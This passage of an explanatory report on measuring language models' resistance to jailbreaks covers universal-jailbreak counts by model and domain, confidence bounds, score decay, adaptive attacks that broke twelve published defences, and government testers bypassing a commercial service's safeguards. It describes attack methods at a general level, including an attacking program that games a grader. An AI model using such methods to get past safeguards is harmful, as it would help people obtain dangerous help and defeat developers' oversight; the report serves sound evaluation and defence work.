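| Model | Random search: universal jailbreaks in 1,000 | 95% interval | Expert-guided: universal jailbreaks in 500 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 | 73.1% to 80.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 | 41.9% to 50.6% |
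| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 | 0% to 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 | 0% to 0.8% |

These percentages are the share of random combinations that each unlocked at least three quarters of the requests in some domain, not attack success rates. The 63 on Grok 4.5 means that 6.3% of the combinations did so. Many others will have worked on a few requests without reaching that threshold, so a model with a zero in the table may still have complied with some requests.

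Timm and colleagues also tested two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks on either.

The results vary more by domain than the totals show. The next table shows the domains in which random search found universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models. For each domain, it also gives the share of the same requests, sent without any attack, that the service blocked before the model began to answer.

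| Domain | Grok 4.5: any found? | Grok 4.5: blocked early | Gemini 3.1 Pro: any found? | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | No | 82% | No | 99% |
| Chemistry | Yes | 39% | Yes | 1% |
| Computer security | Yes | 0% | Yes | 0% |
| Explosives | Yes | 0% | Yes | 0% |
| Radiological and nuclear | Yes | 6% | Yes | 0% |

Biology is the only domain where both services block most plain requests early, and the only one where random search found nothing. The developers' filters are probably the reason. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 1% of plain chemistry requests early, the same as Gemini, but it had no universal jailbreaks in chemistry, so other defences can work too.

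An approval for "chemical and biological" misuse would hide this difference, as would a comparison of totals over time. Testing with expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. The grader's high miss rate in biology also makes a zero there weaker evidence than a zero elsewhere.

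### Putting an interval around a count

The leaderboard table uses Wilson intervals, as Timm and colleagues do. The most familiar 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where x is the number of successes in n trials and p̂ = x/n is the observed share. When x is zero, this interval runs from 0 to 0, but even 1,000 failed attacks don't prove that no attack could work.

Wilson's method avoids this by asking which true shares p would make the observed result unsurprising. It keeps every p for which p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

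[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Random search found 18 universal jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives a p̂ of 1.8% and an interval from 1.1% to 2.8%. For Grok 4.5, the interval is 5.0% to 8.0%. The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain why Grok did worse. When no trial succeeds, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 0.38% for 1,000 trials.

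The interval has a clear meaning for the random search, because a program drew those combinations from a defined pool. It means much less for the expert-guided set, because one person chose all 500, and a different red-teamer could easily have gotten a success rate outside the 73% to 80% range on Grok 4.5.

### What a zero rules out

For a test with no successes there is a shortcut, the rule of three. As with repeated tries at one request, n independent attacks that each have a chance p of success all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing only failures satisfies

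(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Any higher success rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. A run of 1,000 failures therefore gives an upper bound of 0.3%, and 1,500 failures give 0.2%. (The Wilson limit is a little higher because it belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% in each tail.)

The valid bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.3%, from the random search alone. Combining the two searches would give 0.2%, but the rule requires all the trials to be draws from one pool, and the expert's 500 choices are not.

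In a pool of 100 million combinations, even 0.3% would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Nobody has evidence that so many exist, but the test cannot rule it out.

A model can also score zero by luck. If one combination in a thousand works, a random search of 1,000 finds none 37% of the time. Two equally weak models can therefore show zero successes and one success, and a regulator shouldn't treat them differently because of that. For the same reason, a developer that reports no universal jailbreak in 50 attempts has shown only that universal jailbreaks probably make up less than 6% of its attack pool.

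The bound applies only to the pool and to the way the testers drew from it. On the leaderboard, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's, although both sets came from the same 67 techniques. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. An attacker who knows which techniques tend to work will succeed at a different rate from one who picks at random, so neither figure alone measures a model's vulnerability.

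Attacks from outside the pool can give a very different result. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examined six published defences, most of them designed and tested against automatically generated attacks. One defence flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds improbable. This works well against a common automated attack that adds near-gibberish to the request, since nearly 90% of such strings have a perplexity above 1,000. Pratap and colleagues instead used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, and the filter flagged none of them in 3,000 test records. A developer that tested the filter only on the automated strings could have reported an excellent result with a narrow interval.

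Many fixed sets also cover conversations poorly. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study by Conley and Chang (2026), tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks spread over several messages, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Timm and colleagues include some scripted follow-ups, but these stay the same whatever the model replies. They left adaptive attacks for a later version because of the expense, though they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. A regulator can therefore learn least from their zero success rates about the attackers most likely to get through.

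### Why 1,000 combinations are not 1,000 ideas

The 1,000 random combinations contain only 23 core strategies, so each strategy appears in about 43 of them. The 0.3% bound for the pool still holds, however much the combinations resemble each other, because the program drew them separately.

But a regulator usually wants to know about attacks outside the pool, and 43 versions of one idea are much less useful for that than 43 different ideas. If a developer has learned to block a fictional technical manual in any form, the regulator learns almost as much from the first attempt with that strategy as from the next 42.

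Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem. With n trials in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between the outcomes within a group, the trials carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0, the members of a group behave independently. When it is 1, they all succeed or all fail together. The table applies the formula to 1,000 combinations in 23 groups and puts the result into the rule of three.

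| Correlation within a core strategy | Effective number of trials | Upper bound after no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 191 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 23 | 13% |

The bounds are rough and assume the 23 strategies are a fair sample of those an attacker might use. The bounds may well be optimistic, since the next strategy to succeed could be one that nobody has published. A test without successes gives no information about ρ, so the tester would have to estimate it from a weaker model such as Grok 4.5, where some combinations succeeded, and assume the same value applies to the model being tested.

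Shared parts inflate counts of successes too. Timm and colleagues correct for this when they estimate what an attacker would have to spend. They measure the overlap between two combinations as the number of techniques in both divided by the number in either, ignoring techniques that appear in every combination. Two combinations of four techniques that share three have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. If ten equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap with each other to this degree, they count as

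10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6

distinct jailbreaks. The 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 are thus not 385 separate holes, and the developer may be able to close many of them with one change. The correction uses only the combinations that worked, so it cannot adjust a zero.

A developer should tell regulators how many distinct techniques it tested and how many attacks used each. "No success in 10,000 attacks" is weak evidence if the attacks are rewordings of five techniques.

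### How scores decay

A test's attack success rate (ASR) becomes less informative once developers know the attacks in it. Suppose 20 of 100 published attacks work on a model. The developer adds those 20 prompts to its filter's training data, and the ASR falls to zero on the next test. This result doesn't show whether the filter has learned to recognise the underlying techniques, which would make the model safer, or only the prompts' wording, which an attacker could change.

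This can happen even when developers don't intend to cheat. Published prompts end up in training data, and a team that tracks its benchmark score tends to keep the changes that raise that score.

Timm and colleagues allowed for this decay when they built their set. They expected companies to have patched widely circulated prompts, so they kept the mechanism of each public technique and wrote a new version. Before publication, they also gave the affected companies a full copy of the results to help them improve their safeguards. Sharing them was responsible, but a pass on the same combinations next year will be weaker evidence of resistance to jailbreaks than a pass in July 2026 was. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

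Secrecy protects only the parts of a test that stay hidden from developers. MLCommons doesn't publish the wording of its attacks, and its ordinary safety benchmark has a hidden set of requests alongside a public practice set. But Goel and colleagues took the 1,200 requests for the jailbreak benchmark from the practice set, so a developer could train its model to refuse those requests without seeing the attacks. A tester who sends hidden prompts to the developer's own servers also reveals them to the developer.

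A tester can measure the decay by randomly splitting the attacks into two halves, which will be equally difficult on average, and publishing only one. Suppose that a year later 10 of 500 published attacks succeed on a new model (2%), compared with 70 of the 500 hidden ones (14%). The Wilson intervals, 1.1% to 3.6% and 11.2% to 17.3%, are far apart. The developer has fixed the published prompts much more thoroughly than the underlying weaknesses, so the 14% is the better guide to how often an attacker with fresh wording would succeed. If both rates had fallen to 2%, the improvement would be real, at least for attacks of this kind.

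Scores can also fall when the model has not changed. On the vendor F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, where higher scores mean better security, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B dropped from 92.37 to 77.58 between two editions. Published weights stay the same, so the likely cause is a change in the test or in how F5 ran the model. Testers who update their attacks should therefore rerun at least one unchanged model each time. If its score drops by 15 points, a similar drop for a developer's new model is not evidence that the safeguards have become worse.

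### What passing and failing are worth

Alongside the leaderboard, Timm and colleagues published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered version of their listed attacks can reliably get usable help from a model in the five domains. They claim that any model that fails lacks state-of-the-art security, but that a model can pass without being secure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also calls a pass "not a certificate of safety".

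The claim about failure is well supported. Grader error cannot plausibly produce a universal jailbreak, because the grader would have to be wrong on dozens of the 72 requests. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without an attack, and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies met their criteria. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Claude Fable 5 none. The failures were therefore due to the attacks, and not to harmless requests that any model would answer. Better protection was clearly possible, since two competitors withstood the same attacks.

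A failure doesn't show that the model's harmful answers were correct, because nobody checked them. It also doesn't show that the model is still vulnerable, because the developer may have fixed the problem since the test. If the attacks had leaked, a failure reflects worse on the developer, who had already seen them and could have prepared.

How much a pass is worth depends on how many weak models would also pass. Say a regulator starts out thinking it equally likely that a safeguard is weak or sound, where "weak" means that the attacker in the threat model could get past it. Assume that every sound safeguard passes the test, and so do half of the weak ones. After a pass, the probability that the safeguard is weak is

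(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 33%.

That is lower than 50%, but still too high for approval even if a wrong approval is only four times as harmful as a wrong rejection, because approval would then require a probability below 20%. A failed test changes the probability much more. If 1% of sound safeguards fail by mistake, the probability of weakness after a failure is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.005), or 98%.

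The assumption that half of the weak safeguards pass is only an illustration, and the true share depends on the attacker. Few safeguards that are weak against an amateur who copies techniques from a forum would survive 1,500 combinations of those techniques. A pass is therefore good evidence that a safeguard can resist an amateur, but poor evidence that it can resist a skilled attacker who adapts. Davies reports that his team eventually jailbroke every system it tested, so a model with no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard probably has some that a more determined team would find.

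A pass also does not measure how many legitimate chemistry or security questions the filters would block. The leaderboard contains only harmful requests, and Claude Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model answered, even when sent without an attack.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments use the standard as a condition for public procurement and as a way to direct limited testing budgets. The data strongly support the second use. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. A cheap random search therefore shows where a model is weak, even though it greatly understates how weak. In procurement, the standard can justify rejecting a model that fails, but a model that passes should still go through a more expensive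 test.

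## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

In an adaptive test, testers can change their approach after a refusal, as real attackers can. A fixed set of prompts does not allow this. For example, if the bookshop's assistant refuses to name the murderer, a persistent customer may notice that it still discusses arrests and ask who goes to prison in the last chapter.

Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how the system works, and they call a system secure only if it withstands an attacker with that knowledge. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that people who evaluate language models have dropped this assumption and are repeating a mistake from research on image classifiers.

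An attacker can alter a picture so that an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabels it. Researchers published many defences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Carlini and Wagner got past ten detection methods in 2017, and Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke more defences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures did not help for long. Developers got meaningful robustness only when they generated new attacks against the classifier throughout its training, and then only against the kinds of attack they had used.

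A failed automated attack is weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. Programs that needed little computation broke image defences far better than any person could, whereas automated attacks on language models are slow and computationally demanding, and Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely outdo them.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose 12 defences and attacked each one separately. The defences are of four types:

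- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to the text that the model reads.
- Training defences retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about, such as whether a model can still repeat a hidden word after reading the suspect text.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in text that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. For a regulator concerned with jailbreaks, most of this evidence therefore comes from a closely related problem.

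All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores the responses, keeps the most promising prompts and uses them to write the next ones. The budgets varied with the method:

| Method | How it finds better prompts | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts, using feedback on how each one did | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacking model is itself retrained on its scores | 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample |
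| Gradient-based | A program uses the target's internal calculations to choose each change | 256,000 queries for one short string in the method's standard form |
| People | More than 500 contestants write prompts by hand | $20,000 in prizes |

The team deliberately set generous budgets because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. The results therefore support conclusions about well-resourced attackers, but not about amateurs with only a few hours.

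Most of the 12 defences had near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests. The next table gives the designers' figures for MetaSecAlign and Data Sentinel. For seven others, it gives the rates that Nasr and colleagues measured on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the standard fixed attack from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. The remaining three have a dash because the team tested them on benchmarks that do not include that attack.

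| Defence | Type | Fixed or weaker attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% (designers' claim) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
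| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Almost no attacks missed (designers' claim) | Over 80% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's. The benchmarks and attack methods differ, so readers cannot use the table to rank the defences.

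#### What the undefended models add

The study's most useful results may be those for models with no added defence. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 30% of the time without a defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting did almost nothing even against this easier attack. On GPT-5 Mini without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer could have added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini, run the fixed test, reported a 0% attack success rate and credited the filter. A regulator can prevent this by asking for the same test with the safeguard switched off.

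Some defences did help in the same comparison. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would close the gap, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The team also reports how many queries the search needed before its first success. The median was 13 on undefended Gemini, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out every scenario in which the search failed after 800 queries, so they understate the number of queries needed. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the reported median is 73.5, but the search failed in more than half of the scenarios. Counting each failure as more than 800 queries puts the median for all scenarios above 800.

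#### The human attackers

The contestants beat all 40 challenges, although nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

Part of this advantage comes from the number of people, since hundreds could try a scenario that the search attempted only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge that paired GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, about 0.2% of submissions succeeded. A developer could accurately publish that figure, but readers would be badly misled if they took it as the chance that the defence would fail.

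The 12 defences are not a random sample of those available. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because instructions hidden in that text could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, and they probably offer little protection against jailbreaks, because the hostile text comes from the user, whose request the model has to read.

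#### An earlier study of eight defences

A few months earlier, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on agents built from two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, using 100 cases from a public benchmark. Their attacker knew each defence and had access to the models' internals. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 50% against every defence.

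In their tests of filters, one classifier trained to spot prompt injection caught 61% of the original attacks on each agent. After the attacker optimised the text against both the classifier and the agent, the classifier caught 1% of attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

The headline comparison is harder to interpret, because without any defence the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent but only 9% on the Llama agent. If a defence on the Llama agent failed completely, the original attacks would still succeed only 9% of the time, so much of the rise to more than 50% must come from Zhan and colleagues using a stronger attack. The models are also small and old by current standards, and someone attacking a commercial service usually can't see inside the model. The study therefore shows little about how current services would fare, though it is good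 evidence that designers had tested these defences too gently.

### Adapting compared with merely trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets more tries than a fixed prompt does, and more tries make at least one success more likely even if the attacker learns nothing. A test meant to measure adaptation has to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra tries.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) make the clearest attempt at such a test in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a language model must do a job while following a rule, such as protecting a password. Another language model attacks it in a contest of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembers the earlier rounds, but the defender starts each round afresh, as if the attacker had opened a new conversation. A program checks whether the defender broke the rule. Three models played both roles, and each was the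 defender in 315 contests.

| Defender | ASR counting the first round only | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives slightly different figures for the full 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a tester who stopped after the first round would have seen almost nothing.

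Repeated attempts could produce these figures even if the attackers learned nothing. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14%, which is close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. The attacker won 13 of 36 battles when it could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, but none of 36 when it had the same 15 attempts without that history. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap, so the attacker's success in these scenarios depended on what it learned.

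The size of the jump in the table depends partly on how the team ran the test. The team revised its scenarios to let successful attacks emerge over several rounds, which partly explains the low first-round rate. The success rate was also still rising at round 15, so the second column depends on when the team stopped.

#### Why an attack on one model says little about another

Jain and colleagues also resent the prompts from 62 successful battles, unchanged. The prompts succeeded in 67% of trials against the model they had originally worked on and in 12% of trials against the other two models.

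Fixed sets give such low attack success rates on well-defended models partly because testers usually collect the attacks from elsewhere, and an attack developed on one model often fails on another. Transfer also depends on the direction. Prompts that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas prompts that had beaten Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. If the same holds for jailbreaks, a set of attacks collected from weaker models will make a stronger model look safer than it is.

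The choice of attacker also changes the result. The best single attacking model found 24 distinct successful inputs against Gemini, and the three attackers together found 53, though some of the increase comes from having three times as many battles. In a separate competition, where every entrant had to use the same underlying model, the ASR varied by 23 percentage points depending on whose attacking software was used. A developer who reports that "an adaptive attacker" failed, without describing the attacker, leaves out much of what the reader needs to know.

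#### Adaptive tests can also show that a defence works

In six scenarios, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original instructions over later text that contradicted them. Against an attacker that could still adapt, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. The effect depended heavily on the kind of attack. Successes fell from 13 of 45 battles to none in a scenario where the attacker forged a statement from someone in authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the scenario with the secret password.

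An average over all the scenarios would have hidden both results. It can also hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have similar totals, but in a repeat of the password scenario Opus failed in 30 of 60 battles and GPT-5.4 in 6.

### Research prototypes and deployed services

Developers reasonably object that most of the broken defences were research prototypes. Testers attacked them one at a time, without the monitoring and account bans that a commercial service uses. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may be blocked before one succeeds.

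Bans could help a great deal, but the benefit depends on how many attempts the other safeguards force an attacker to make and on whether the service detects the failures. If a service flags every failed attempt and bans an account after five, an attacker who succeeds on the 14th attempt, the median for Gemini with Spotlighting, loses two accounts. An attacker who needs 800 attempts loses about 160.

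A defender may also do better when it can see what the attacker has already tried. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the earlier rounds of an attack, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17. When they also adjusted the attacker's instructions to suit a continuous conversation, the attacker won only 8. A service that links attempts from the same account might benefit similarly, although the experiment tested a model's memory, not a monitoring system.

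The objection is weaker for filters, because Model Armor is a commercial Google product and the adaptive search succeeded against it 90% of the time. But the best test of the objection is a complete service from a leading developer.

#### Two results on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 with refusal training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews suspicious conversations, and account enforcement. In the following week, FAR.AI used a fixed search and found no universal jailbreak for it. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

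OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) confirms the second result. The institute's jailbreaks worked in computer security and could keep working throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. They often took only hours to develop and did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI treats jailbreaks that work throughout long tasks as the most serious kind. It argues that a jailbreak for a single request gives an attacker little, because a real cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model.

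The two tests differed in almost every respect:

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Week of 13 July, after release | Several rounds before release |
| Attacks | Chosen in advance | Revised as testing went on |
| Inside information that shaped the attacks | None | The reviewing model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy, and the classifiers' verdicts in real time |
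| Where the result applies | Five domains | Computer security |
| Meaning of "universal" | Works on more than 75% of requests in a domain | Works on many prohibited requests without a redesign |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | Some in every round |

The results are compatible. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger service than the institute did. But the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, which suggests the fixes did not remove the underlying weakness.

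The same thing happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute found one. For two models in a row, skilled testers found a universal jailbreak despite a clean result on a fixed set.

These results don't show how much of the difference is due to adaptation and how much to skill or inside information. The institute's testers could see which classifier had flagged a prompt, while an outside attacker has to guess why it failed. Separating these causes would require equally skilled teams to attack the same version of the service, some with the extra access and some without.

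The institute got past one of the most heavily defended services on the market, so prototypes are not the only systems that fail. The objection about prototypes may still hold for account bans. OpenAI's description of the institute's tests does not mention any bans, and testers who receive the classifiers' verdicts directly can refine an attack in a way that might get a customer banned. A developer who relies on bans can measure their effect separately and add it as a time penalty, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

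#### When an adaptive result turns into a fixed one

The system card also reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI then tested the best one on a benchmark of computer-security tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so there was practically no jailbreak tax. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. This rate fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

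The 10.0% came from an attacker who had searched for weaknesses in this particular system, whereas the 0% came from sending a known attack to a system that OpenAI had since changed to stop it. The second result is from a fixed test with only one attack, and it shows that the repair worked on that attack. A figure comparable to the 10.0% would require a new search against the strengthened system, with a similar budget.

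### What a proof about guardrails establishes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) uses a mathematical proof to address whether any safeguard could be free of jailbreaks. Vassilev is a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes the AI disregard them.

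The proof extends a 1931 result by the logician Kurt Gödel. He showed that any mathematical theory built on finitely many axioms, or basic statements, either leaves some questions unsettled or contradicts itself, and that adding more axioms does not fix this. Vassilev argues that a finite set of guardrails has the same kind of limit. Human language makes the defender's task harder, because there are unlimited ways to hide a harmful purpose in ordinary text.

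A regulator can firmly reject any claim that a model cannot be jailbroken. NIST makes the narrower claim that conventional security models can never make AI completely unassailable. The theorem must apply only to systems that do useful work, since a service that gave the same refusal to every message could not be jailbroken.

The theorem does not help with most of what a regulator has to decide. It shows that a successful prompt exists but gives no method for finding it. Whether an attacker finds one depends on how many prompts there are to try and how long the attacker has. The existence of one such prompt also does not show that it would work on other requests, or that the answer would be accurate enough to use. Above all, the theorem applies equally to the best and the worst safeguards, so it cannot justify approving one model and rejecting another.

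Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continual updates and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, and this advice fits the evidence. He told Help Net Security that the aim is to make new attacks take more resources to find than attackers have. OpenAI describes much the same goal. It expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model and tries to make them take considerable time and effort to discover.

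### What makes an adaptive test credible

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the testers were unskilled, badly informed or short of time. Nasr and colleagues argue that an evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. How much evidence a failed attack provides of a safeguard's strength depends on how the developer set up the test.

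#### Knowledge of the defence

Testers should know how the safeguard works, because that knowledge can make attacks more successful. When MELON, one of the secret-knowledge defences, protected an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% once it had the published description. A developer who kept the design secret would have reported the lower figure, which would have stopped being accurate as soon as someone described the defence online.

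Giving testers full information can also make a service look weaker than it is against ordinary outsiders. The solution is to say exactly what the testers knew, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.6. Besides the institute, it gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month to test, with access to the reviewing model's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. If such a team finds nothing, the result also applies to attackers who know less, provided they have no more skill or time.

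#### A stated budget

The developer should report the number of queries and people, the computing time and the money spent. It should also show how the success rate grew as the testers used up the budget, so that readers can judge whether they stopped too early. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, so a slightly longer run of the same search would probably have added little. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the curve was still rising at the end, so the final rate is only a lower bound on what a more patient attacker would achieve.

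A large budget does not make up for a weak method. The search that levelled off at 69% had plenty of queries left, and people still succeeded in every scenario where it had failed. The institute found universal jailbreaks, often within hours, in the same model on which OpenAI spent 700,000 GPU hours.

#### Independent testers

The designers of a defence are often best placed to find its weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues urge them to spend time looking. But designers also have the least to gain from finding any, so a regulator should want at least one testing team whose pay and future contracts do not depend on the result.

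Independence can conflict with expertise. OpenAI says its private testers have worked with it over many releases and know its systems well, which makes them efficient. A regulator who sees only their results has to trust that a long commercial relationship has not made the testers lenient. Using several teams reduces this worry and tends to find more weaknesses, since different attackers discover different ones.

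#### Proof that the team can break something

Before trusting a team that found no jailbreaks, a regulator should ask what else the same team has broken with the same budget. Experimenters call this check a positive control. A laboratory that tests water for bacteria also tests a sample it knows is contaminated, and if the test finds no bacteria in that sample, the laboratory distrusts all its results.

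Let s be the chance that the team gets past a safeguard that is in fact weak. Suppose that the regulator starts with a 50% probability that the safeguard is weak, and that the team never reports a bypass of a sound one. If the team finds nothing, the probability of weakness becomes

(1 − s) / (2 − s).

Suppose that a system is equally likely to be weak or strong before testing, and that a red team which adapts its attacks breaks a weak system with probability s and never breaks a strong one. If the team fails to break a system, the probability that the system is weak is (1 − s)/(2 − s). When a wrong approval is four times as harmful as a wrong rejection, this probability must be below 20% to justify approval, so s must be above 75%. Evaluators can check s with positive controls, which are systems already known to be weak. If the team breaks all n controls it attempts, s is at least 0.05^(1/n)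 with 95% confidence.

| Weak systems attempted, all broken | s is at least | Probability of weakness if the team then finds nothing, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 49% |
| 5 | 55% | 31% |
| 11 | 76% | 19% |
| 20 | 86% | 12% |
| 50 | 94% | 5.5% |

One successful control is therefore weak statistical evidence, although it does rule out a team or set-up that could never have found anything. The conclusion also depends on the starting probability that the safeguard is weak. Against highly skilled attackers this should be far above 50%, given that Davies's team has broken every system it has tested. If it is 90%, then even after 11 successful controls a clean result leaves up to a 68% probability that the safeguard is weak.

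The controls must also resemble the system under test. FAR.AI's search had a form of positive control, because the same attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This shows that the search can detect weaknesses as large as theirs, but not that it can detect the smaller ones the institute found in GPT-5.6 Sol. A better control would be an earlier version of the same service with a known weakness the developer has since repaired, or the current version with one layer switched off. The testers should not know which version they are attacking, or they may try harder on the one they expect to break.

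#### Checking the successes

An adaptive attacker can exploit the grader as well as the safeguard. Unlike a fixed test, an adaptive test selects for the grader's mistakes, because the attacking program keeps and builds on prompts that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Nasr and colleagues saw this when testing StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. The attacking program learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the target more likely to echo it and produced a high score without showing anything about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand, and a regulator should expect the same of any adaptive test.

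## Measuring the time to the first bypass

Skilled attackers who adapt their methods eventually get past almost every safeguard, so a regulator needs to know how long that takes. The time to first bypass is the working time a specified team needs to find its first jailbreak that meets a specified standard. When that time is longer, more attackers give up, and those who continue leave more failed attempts for the developer to notice.

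### Whose hours, and to reach what

Suppose three people attack the bookshop's assistant together from nine until five. At five, one of them gets the murderer's name using an idea she started on at two. The first bypass took eight hours by the clock, 24 hours of combined work, or three hours counted from when she started on that idea.

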